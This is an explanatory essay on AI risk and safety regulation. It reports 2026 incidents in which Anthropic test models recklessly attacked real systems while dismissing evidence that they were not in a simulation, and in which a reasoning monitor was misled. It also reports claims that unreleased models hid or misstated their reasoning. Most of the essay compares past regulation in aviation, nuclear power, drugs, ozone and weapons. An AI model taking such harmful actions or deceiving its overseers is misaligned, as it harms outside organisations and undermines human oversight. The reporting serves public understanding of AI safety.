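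These errors were limited but hard to see. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its July report had noticed nothing. The January case went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had published a failure of its own, so it learned more from another company's disclosure than from its own monitoring.

Anthropic also took time to draw the right lesson. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had said they thought they were in a simulation. In September, after a closer study, it withdrew that reading and concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it more obvious that the model was on the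 real internet, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did.

Anthropic's usual checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious. The company has since added tests for such misconduct, stricter rules for outside testing partners, and monitors that can block such actions as they happen. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, which shows that studying errors has brought real progress but is far from solving the problem. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

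Holding back public release would not have prevented any of this. The models ran without some of the safeguards that released versions have, because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. A model can therefore be more dangerous in a poorly isolated test than in public use.

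### Models that companies use but don't release

A company may also use a model extensively without releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described an exploratory "Model 2" that it used heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, but had no plans to release.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and that some hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others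 wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of the model. It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Unlike a delay in training, a delay in release postpones only other people's access to a capability, not the capability itself.

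Restricting a model to internal use protects against some dangers. Outsiders can't misuse the model without access to it, and a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than a billion customers. But the restriction protects much less against a model that acts recklessly or deceives its overseers, because it would do so on the company's own systems. If the model also writes code and data for its successor, its flaws may pass into the next model before anyone outside the company has examined it.

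If companies release more slowly but develop at the same speed, outsiders fall further behind. Suppose that capability doubles every four months and that the public gets each model two months after the company does. The company's best model is then about 1.4 times as capable as the public one. If the delay grows to eight months, the company's model is four times as capable. Independent researchers would be studying systems that no longer resemble the company's newest ones, and legislators would be judging the danger by products that seem safer than the models already in use inside the company. Customers couldn't report faults in those models, and rules that apply only at release wouldn't cover them. Most of the people who could describe them would be employees, whose employer has a financial interest in what they say.

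A company can avoid much of this by letting outsiders examine models it hasn't released. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, investigate the four testing incidents, with broad access to records and permission for employees to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and both must agree to extend it. If outsiders had regular access on similar terms from when a company first used a model internally, they could find its faults without exposing it to public misuse.

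## Check what past safety regulation did to risk

Independent inspection, staged approval and compulsory accident reporting are much older than AI, and their effects on risk are partly known. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals prevented enormous harm, and safety rules probably account for much of the fall in airline deaths. The nuclear shutdowns in Japan and Germany seem to have caused more deaths than they prevented. Drug approval and weapons treaties have mixed records.

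A rule can reduce the danger it targets and still leave people less safe, because they may switch to something more dangerous or wait longer for something protective. What matters is therefore

net lives saved = deaths prevented − deaths caused by substitutes − deaths caused by delay.

American airlines let children under two fly on a parent's lap. Thomas Newman and colleagues estimated in 2003 that requiring safety seats for these children would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year. But families would have to buy another ticket, and if more than 5 to 10 percent of them drove instead, the extra road deaths would outnumber the lives saved. The Federal Aviation Administration has never required the seats, partly for this reason.

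### Aviation

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, measures how likely passengers are to die each time they board an airliner. His worldwide figures appear in newmobility.news' *MIT* (2024).

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

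The risk fell by a factor of 39, halving about every nine years. Barnett compares this to Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on a chip, according to MIT News.

Aviation regulators act both before and after accidents. A manufacturer needs a certificate for each new design, one for its factory and one for every aircraft it builds. To get the design certificate, engineers work out how each system could fail. They must show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is expected to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault can cause it.

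The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes in the United States. It is independent of the FAA, and lawyers can't use its conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for people to tell investigators the truth. The board can only recommend changes, but the FAA can order every owner of an aircraft model to repair it or stop flying it. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties.

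It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to regulation. Barnett mainly credits technological advances such as collision-avoidance systems. But in the United States, a 1987 law required airlines to install those systems, so both the technology and the law deserve some credit. Congress passed the law the year after a mid-air collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people. Airlines also have reasons to avoid crashes apart from regulation, since crashes frighten customers away.

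Differences in airline safety between countries suggest that institutions matter a lot. Barnett found that the risk per boarding in the most dangerous group of countries was more than thirty times the risk in the safest group. Airlines everywhere buy many of the same aircraft, but pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and the quality of government oversight differ. Poverty may also explain part of the gap.

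In 1978, Congress stopped regulating American air fares and routes but kept the safety rules. Flying became cheaper and kept getting safer. Supporters of deregulation and supporters of strict safety rules can both cite this case.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. This arrangement failed with the 737 MAX. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017 by amending an existing certificate, because it was the twelfth variation on a design from the 1960s, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that one MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed less than five months later,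 killing 157.

In both crashes, new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it a false reading. Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety. According to Good Morning America, the House investigators concluded that this concealed important information from pilots and helped Boeing avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a strong reason to present the aircraft as familiar.

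In their report on the Boeing 737 Max, the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff blamed Boeing's engineers and managers, but also "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, denied that the certification system was broken but conceded that it could improve.

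Regulators also learned from accidents more slowly than they should have. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. After the second crash, which brought the death toll to 346, governments around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA was among the last to do so. It let the aircraft fly again after 20 months, with the software fault corrected and new training.

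### Nuclear power compared with fossil fuels

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares energy sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
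| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure assumes that Chernobyl killed 433 people and Fukushima 2,314. Some estimates for Chernobyl are far higher, but nuclear power would be as deadly as gas only if its accidents had killed about 275,000 people, a hundred times the assumed total. The figures for fossil fuels come from European power stations with good pollution controls, and Our World in Data thinks global death rates may be four to nine times higher.

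A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If it replaces coal, it prevents about 200 deaths a year, so a rule that delays it by five years leads to about 1,000 deaths. If it replaces gas, the same delay leads to about 120. These numbers don't show how dangerous reactors would be with weaker rules. Nuclear power's low death rate could equally be a result of regulation, though growth advocates often cite it as proof that regulation is excessive.

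### Japan's shutdown after Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011. By May 2012, every reactor in Japan had stopped. Power companies burned imported coal, oil and gas instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions.

In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) asked whether people died because they could not afford to heat their homes. They used monthly data from 21 large cities for 2007 to 2014. Electricity prices generally rose more in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, and regulators approved the rises at different times. These differences let the economists separate the effect of prices from the effects of the earthquake and national energy-saving campaigns.

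They found that a 10 percent rise in price cut household electricity use by about 3 percent, and that very cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more. Of the average 1,683 deaths a year caused by cold weather in these cities, they attributed 320 to the price increases. That makes 1,280 deaths over four years, or more than 4,500 if the rest of Japan responded in the same way.

By comparison, the evacuation had killed an estimated 1,232 people by March 2015, and one projection put eventual deaths from radiation at 130. The shutdown would therefore have had to prevent at least two or three more accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years, or one much larger accident, to save as many people as it killed.

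The national figure is less certain than the figure for the 21 cities. The price effect appeared only at temperatures below freezing, which are common in Sapporo and rare in Tokyo, so applying the result elsewhere assumes a similar climate and heating. But higher prices caused about as many deaths in those cities alone as the evacuation caused in the whole country. Unlike researchers who estimated deaths from regulatory costs in general, the three economists could link a particular cost to a particular cause of death.

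### Germany's phase-out

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated the effects of the 2011 closures in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data to predict how much each power station would produce under given conditions, then used it to simulate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. Deschenes explains in *Out of phase* that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even though Germany was also building a lot of wind and solar power.

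One estimate puts the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The figure of 1,100 deaths a year, often quoted in news reports, comes from a 2019 working paper that counted only deaths in Germany. The Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* explains that the working paper valued the pollution deaths at $8.7 billion a year and each life at $7.9 million.

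We can use the figure of 1,100 deaths a year to estimate how bad a nuclear accident would have to be to justify the closures. If each of the eight reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident per year, a common safety target, their combined chance would have been 0.08 percent. An accident would then have to kill about 1.4 million people to balance the 1,100 deaths a year. If accidents were three times as likely, each would still have to kill about 460,000. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the danger significantly to think the phase-out worthwhile. The phase-out also reduced nuclear waste, a benefit that is hard to value.

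A 2015 survey found that 81 percent of Germans supported the policy. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, especially if they remember Chernobyl, but can't link a particular death from heart or lung disease to a particular coal plant.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

While both shutdowns concerned existing reactors, the argument in the United States is mostly about reactors that nobody built. Reactors finished in the late 1980s cost several times as much for the same capacity as those finished around 1970, even after adjusting for inflation. Critics blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which often changed its rules while reactors were under construction, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Builders then had to tear out and redo finished work.

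Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down these costs in 2020 and attributed roughly a third of the increase to safety requirements. Much of the rest came from lower worker productivity and higher spending on engineering and supervision. This split is uncertain because a rule that forces workers to redo their work also makes them look less productive. South Korea has safety regulators too, but its costs fell as it built the same few designs repeatedly. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, used a licensing process designed to settle safety questions in advance. They still opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because construction began before the detailed design was complete. So licensing reform alone is unlikely to make reactors cheap.

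### Nuclear licensing reform in 2025 and 2026

Congress asked for quicker reactor reviews in a 2024 law, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to license reactors faster. The NRC's new rules differ in their effects on safety, so it makes sense to judge each one separately.

Some rule changes mainly affect the timetable. The NRC used to finish its technical review before hearing objections from the public, and hearings often took years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a rule under which the hearing starts during the review, and most should finish in about a year. The standards for reactors stay the same. The NRC explains that another October 2026 rule lets companies use evidence from demonstration reactors that the Energy Department or the military has authorised. A company must still show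 how its reactor differs from the demonstration.

The NRC has also created a licensing route for designs that don't use ordinary water cooling, such as molten salt reactors. Officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by up to half, according to NEI Magazine. In July 2026 the agency proposed a much wider, 553-page overhaul, as Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

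Other changes reduce scrutiny or loosen a standard. An independent expert committee will now focus on new designs and the most important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This saves time, but the committee may miss a problem in a design that, like the 737 MAX, looks familiar.

The most disputed proposal would end a 50-year-old requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even where it is already below the legal limit. The requirement rests on a model in which every dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). The model is hard to test because any cancers caused by low doses are difficult to distinguish from other cancers.

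Supporters of eliminating the radiation safety rule call it a moving target. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that the rule already allows people to weigh costs, and that the NRC should improve it instead (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). He also objects to a plan to raise one emissions limit from 10 to 25 millirem a year. A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem, and the overall limit for the public would stay at 100 millirem a year.

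Kathryn Higley, who heads the body that Congress chartered to advise on radiation, sees merits and problems on both sides. A worker who wears a full protective suit and respirator to avoid a small dose moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could be more harmful than the radiation. But the U.S. limit for workers is 5,000 millirem a year, while the international recommendation is an average of 2,000. American workers' doses have stayed far below the U.S. limit under the old requirement, and Higley thinks the country may need to adopt the lower limit if the requirement is dropped.

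Accident statistics will take a long time to show whether these reforms are safe. The United States has about 94 reactors. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident per year, the chance of at least one accident in ten years is 9 percent. If the reforms doubled each reactor's risk, that chance would be 17 percent. A decade without an accident would be likely in either case, so inspectors will have to rely on smaller signs such as equipment failures and workers' radiation doses.

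### Medicines

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness around 1960, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had used powers from a 1938 law to refuse approval because she wasn't satisfied with the evidence that the drug was safe. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. It also ended a system in which a drug went on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time.

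In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the 1962 law. He used the size of the drug market to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. They introduced about 40 a year before it and about 16 a year afterwards, and he attributed nearly all of the drop to the law. He found little sign that the drugs that reached patients were more effective than before. He estimated the net loss to patients at 5 to 10 percent of their spending on drugs.

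His critics answered that new drugs had become harder to find everywhere and that the decline had begun before 1962. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the stricter rules, regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug in the United States. That is a large effect, but much smaller than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

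The number of new drugs also doesn't show how good they were. The 1962 law made the FDA re-examine drugs introduced since 1938. By 1984 it had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, almost a third, ineffective. Losing access to those products did patients little harm, and some may have switched to treatments that worked. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, says its reviewers had already been asking for evidence of effectiveness before 1962. If so, comparing the years before and after 1962 misses some of regulation's benefits and harms.

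Regulators can cause deaths by delaying a good drug or approving a harmful one, and the heart drug practolol illustrates both risks. In the 1970s, when practolol was on sale in Britain but not in the United States, the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. It was later found to damage some patients' eyes and internal tissues, and its maker withdrew it from general use. American patients avoided those injuries, but they waited years longer than British patients for similar drugs without the defect.

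More recent evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for faster decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. Even if the faster reviews caused all the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, the loss was at most about 56,000 years of life. The faster reviews seem to have saved lives, and the speed came largely from extra staff rather than a lower standard of proof.

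But Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before its new deadlines were several times as likely as other drugs to have serious safety problems later. One bad approval can also do a lot of damage. The painkiller Vioxx caused an estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States between 1999 and 2004.

### Why regulators delay and companies hurry

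When the FDA approves a dangerous drug, newspapers can name the victims and Congress can question the officials responsible. People who die because it delayed a good drug die of diseases they already had, and their families seldom know that a treatment was waiting for approval. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could not find a single case in which Congress had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

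An example with invented numbers shows how this affects decisions. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 5 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would kill 4,000 people before anyone noticed. Another year of trials would reveal the flaw if it existed.

| Deaths if the drug is flawed | Expected deaths from approving now | Expected deaths from waiting a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
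| 4,000 | 200 | 950 | Approve |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 950 | Wait |

In the first row, an official who expects blame only for deaths caused by the drug will wait, and on average 750 more people will die. In the second row, the same official makes the right choice. Excessive caution does much more harm when a product's worst outcome is limited than when a mistake could be enormous.

Companies have the opposite incentives. They earn nothing until they can sell a product, competitors may sell one first, and, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, they bear only part of the harm. If a disaster is bad enough to bankrupt a company, its owners would lose no more if it were a hundred times worse. When a regulator gives its job to the company's employees, as the FAA did with Boeing, it brings this bias into the approval process.

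Victims of delay can become visible if they organise. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later created quicker routes to approval for serious diseases. Excessive caution also depends on earlier disasters. The FDA fears another thalidomide, but the victims of a catastrophe that has never happened are as invisible as the victims of delay. An official who allowed something with a small chance of causing one would probably face no criticism, because usually nothing would go wrong. Congress dropped money for pandemic prevention soon after Covid, which suggests that even a recent disaster may not be enough to produce caution. Critics are right that the FDA is too cautious about many drugs, but we shouldn't assume that a regulator of a new and untested danger would be too.

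### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were useful in refrigerators and spray cans, but they also destroyed ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year. In their model, the world loses 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the Montreal Protocol and its later amendments will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. These figures assume that nobody would ever have acted without the protocol, but governments would surely have done something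 as skin cancer increased. Even a twenty-year delay would have been very harmful, though, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

The Montreal Protocol had several advantages. A handful of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could develop replacements. Members gave other countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out, and rich countries paid for poorer ones to switch. Scientists could also check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. After China tightened enforcement, emissions fell again.

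Some of the risk moved elsewhere. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too. But CFCs also trap a great deal of heat, so the Montreal Protocol still slowed global warming overall.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, only nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, nearly every other country has promised not to acquire them and accepts inspections of its nuclear materials. Many of these countries may never have wanted a bomb, so the treaty doesn't explain all of the difference. In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each country was to join, and still found that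 members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan also gave those countries an alternative to building their own bomb.

The treaty has also had serious failures. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also promises members help with civilian nuclear power, and Fuhrmann found in an earlier study that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes. The treaty has done less to limit countries that already had the bomb. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, mainly because of decisions and agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, made outside the treaty. The last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear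 weapons expired in February 2026.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no regular inspections. Ord points out in *The Precipice* that its budget is smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, signed it and then expanded its secret weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Countries spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets.

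The convention may have strengthened the taboo against using disease as a weapon and discouraged some governments from pursuing such weapons. It also left the governments that obeyed it knowing less about what the Soviet Union was making. It is unclear whether the convention lowered the total risk.

### What the successes have in common

The rules that worked best dealt with harm that people could measure and events that happened often enough to learn from. There was also a safer substitute, and someone could enforce the rules.

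| Rule | Measurable harm | Repeated events | Substitute | Enforcement | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline safety rules | Yes | Yes | Safer equipment | Grounding aircraft | Probably much lower |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Continuous damage | Other chemicals | Trade limits, air monitoring | Much lower |
| Drug approval | Partly | Yes | Sometimes an older drug | Sales ban | Disputed |
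| Nuclear shutdowns | Partly | Few accidents | Mostly fossil fuels | Closing reactors | Probably higher |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Partly | Few cases | Alliances | Inspections, sanctions | Probably lower |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Hardly | Few known cases | Conventional weapons | Very little | Unclear |

Six cases are too few to prove which features matter most, but the nuclear shutdowns show that enforcement isn't enough. Germany and Japan fully enforced their decisions, but the outcome was bad because the substitute for nuclear power was worse. Armies had plenty of alternatives to biological weapons, but the treaty banning them was hard to enforce because nobody could tell who was cheating.

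### From frequent accidents to a harm that may happen once

At roughly four billion boardings a year, Barnett's latest figure implies about 300 airline deaths a year. If a new rule doubled or halved that number, statisticians could tell within several years. They have no such record for nuclear war, which hasn't happened in the 77 years since the first Soviet bomb. The chance of avoiding one for that long would be 93 percent if the risk were 0.1 percent a year, and still 5 percent if it were 3.8 percent a year. Statisticians therefore can't tell from the record whether the system is fairly safe or very dangerous, let alone what a single treaty did.

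An average can depend mostly on one event, as with the pandemic forecasts. The 1975 failure of the Banqiao dam in China killed about 171,000 of the roughly 176,000 people who died in hydropower accidents between 1965 and 2021. Without that accident, hydropower looks about as safe as wind. Anyone judging dams by their ordinary accidents before 1975 would have underestimated the danger about thirtyfold.

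Some lessons from frequent accidents still apply to catastrophes. Smaller incidents, such as a laboratory worker catching a virus or a false missile alarm, often come before a catastrophe. A confidential reporting system like NASA's can collect reports of these incidents and help people fix their causes, which helps prevent a catastrophe if the same kinds of mistake would cause it. It is less useful against deliberate attacks or new kinds of failure. The evidence about motives also applies, because a company under pressure to sell will tend to underestimate a danger whether it might kill 300 people or everyone.

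The harm a regulation causes is much easier to measure than the benefit of preventing a disaster that has never happened. Japan's electricity prices rose within a few years, and economists could count the resulting deaths. Officials who accept only benefits they can observe will reject every rule against a disaster that has not occurred, but they could justify any rule if they accepted every imaginable disaster as a reason.

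The calculation for Germany avoids both mistakes. Suppose a rule will cause 1,000 deaths a year through higher prices or delay, and the feared catastrophe would kill 100 million people. The rule prevents as many expected deaths as it causes if it cuts the yearly chance of that catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Nobody can observe such a small change, so the rule's supporters have to explain step by step how the rule would produce it, and which smaller failures would show that the rule isn't working.

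## Assess a rule for advanced AI

Someone judging a rule for advanced AI can't yet count the lives it has saved, but can ask five things about it.

- Which risk does it cover? Testing whether a model can break into computers doesn't reveal whether it would help someone make a virus.
- Can anyone measure that risk? Testers can count the software flaws a model finds, but they have no agreed way to measure whether a future model will resist its developer's control.
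- Whom does it bind? A rule that applies only at release leaves out models that a company keeps for its own use.
- What happens if a company or a model fails? The result might be a public report, a fine, a ban on release, or nothing.
- What protection does it delay? The people waiting for a new model may include vaccine researchers and the programmers who repair hospital software.

### A three-month test

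Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law requires three months of testing before a new model's release. The tests catch 60 percent of dangerous releases, and the developers then fix the fault. Meanwhile the world faces a background risk of catastrophe of 0.4 percent a year, mostly from pandemics. The new model would halve that risk by helping researchers develop vaccines, so the delay costs

0.4% × ½ × ¼ of a year = 0.05 percentage points.

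If the release carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, testing removes 0.6 percentage points of it, twelve times the 0.05 points that the delay adds. If the release risk is only 0.05 percent, testing removes 0.03 points, less than the delay adds, so the law makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. The law leaves the total risk unchanged when the release risk is 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.08 percent.

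| What changes | Cost of the law, in points | Release risk above which testing pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.08% |
| The tests take one month | 0.017 | 0.03% |
| The tests catch only 20% of dangerous releases | 0.05 | 0.25% |
| The model would cut the background risk by a tenth, not a half | 0.01 | 0.02% |
| Half the danger comes from the company's own use before release | 0.05 | 0.17% |
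| The tests also hold back one safe model in ten for another year | 0.07 | 0.12% |

People who disagree about such a law can use the table to find which number they disagree about. It also suggests ways to improve the law. Testers could start during development, which would shorten the wait. Vaccine researchers could also have early access, as software defenders did with Mythos Preview, so that the delay would do much less harm.

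### Would governments use the power well?

The example assumes that regulators want to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that they mostly don't. Nearly all the harm from an existential catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after its next election, so he expects governments to neglect it, as he thinks they have neglected public debt and climate change. But governments have strong reasons to want AI for their armed forces and police. He says they regulated civilian nuclear power so strictly that the industry stagnated, while they raced each other to build nuclear bombs. If they treat AI the same way, regulation will slow the useful applications while the most dangerous ones advance.

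He also expects lawmakers to look after well-organised groups. At a Senate hearing on AI in 2023, one senator asked about royalties for local news and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

David Mathers, replying to Tabarrok on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that regulation and militarisation are separate choices. A government can leave OpenAI alone and still spend heavily on military AI, so the danger of militarisation is no reason not to regulate OpenAI. As long as commercial laboratories do most of the basic research, rules that slow them will also slow the military, whether or not the government intends it. This argument is weaker if governments exempt their own projects and build up their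 own laboratories, as they did with nuclear weapons.

In the LessWrong discussion of Tabarrok's essay, another commenter asked why anyone should instead trust companies that care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners care about the future because it affects what their property will sell for. He argued that a farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm, but a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. This argument works for farms because the buyer would suffer the damage and so pays less. An AI company's share price reflects only the harm the company might have to pay for, which is a small part of the harm in a catastrophe.

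Tabarrok's other example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, which makes American agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Environmentalists won the law they wanted, but he says it now has exemptions for oil, gas and highways and none for solar farms, wind farms or high-speed rail. He thinks AI safety campaigners should expect something similar. The commenter tlevin replied that some laws do backfire, but that Tabarrok would have to show that NEPA is a better guide to AI than the Clean Air Act or the bans on CFCs. The record in the last section contains both kinds of result, which supports tlevin's view that we have to judge each rule individually. Another commenter pointed out that the people who persuaded Germany to fund solar research in the early 2000s didn't also have to support closing its nuclear reactors.

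Kokotajlo accepts much of the criticism. He wrote on LessWrong that regulation often goes wrong, and that he had at times considered capture by the industry the most likely outcome, but that a world without rules for AGI would be in even more danger. The AI researcher Richard Ngo distrusts that reasoning. He argues that someone who puts the chance of disaster at 80 percent may accept almost any rule, but at 10 percent, a rule that led to a totalitarian government, or put less competent people in charge of controlling AI, could easily do more harm than good. Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it, and said he wanted only targeted rules. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret. Ngo's objection is much weaker against that rule than against a state takeover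 of AI research.

### What regulators can't know yet

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners can't gather all the knowledge that people across an economy use in their decisions. Regulators have the same problem with a technology that its own makers don't fully understand. In an interview for AEI, the think tank where Pethokoukis works, the regulation scholar Bronwyn Howell explains this by comparing AI with medicines. Precaution assumes that regulators know which harms to look for. They know roughly who might be harmed by a new drug (the people who take it) and have some idea of a safe dose from earlier science, but they often know neither for a general-purpose AI model.

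Amodei reports that when Anthropic fixed a list of safety requirements in advance for its own voluntary rules, items that mattered very little could take up 95 percent of the work, while some of the biggest dangers weren't on the list. A law is much harder to rewrite than a company's own list.

A rule can reduce the problem by requiring information that the company already has instead of prescribing a method. It can also cover only a few dangers for which there is good evidence, and require a yearly review. But a company that writes its own safety plan may promise very little, so the regulator still needs to know enough to recognise an empty promise.

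Waiting for better knowledge can make a technology harder to control. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma can be cited by growth advocates who argue that early rules will be badly aimed and by safety researchers who argue that later rules will come too late. Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct. By that standard, a law that expires after three years is better than a permanent one, and offering a model through the company's own computers is better than letting everyone download it.

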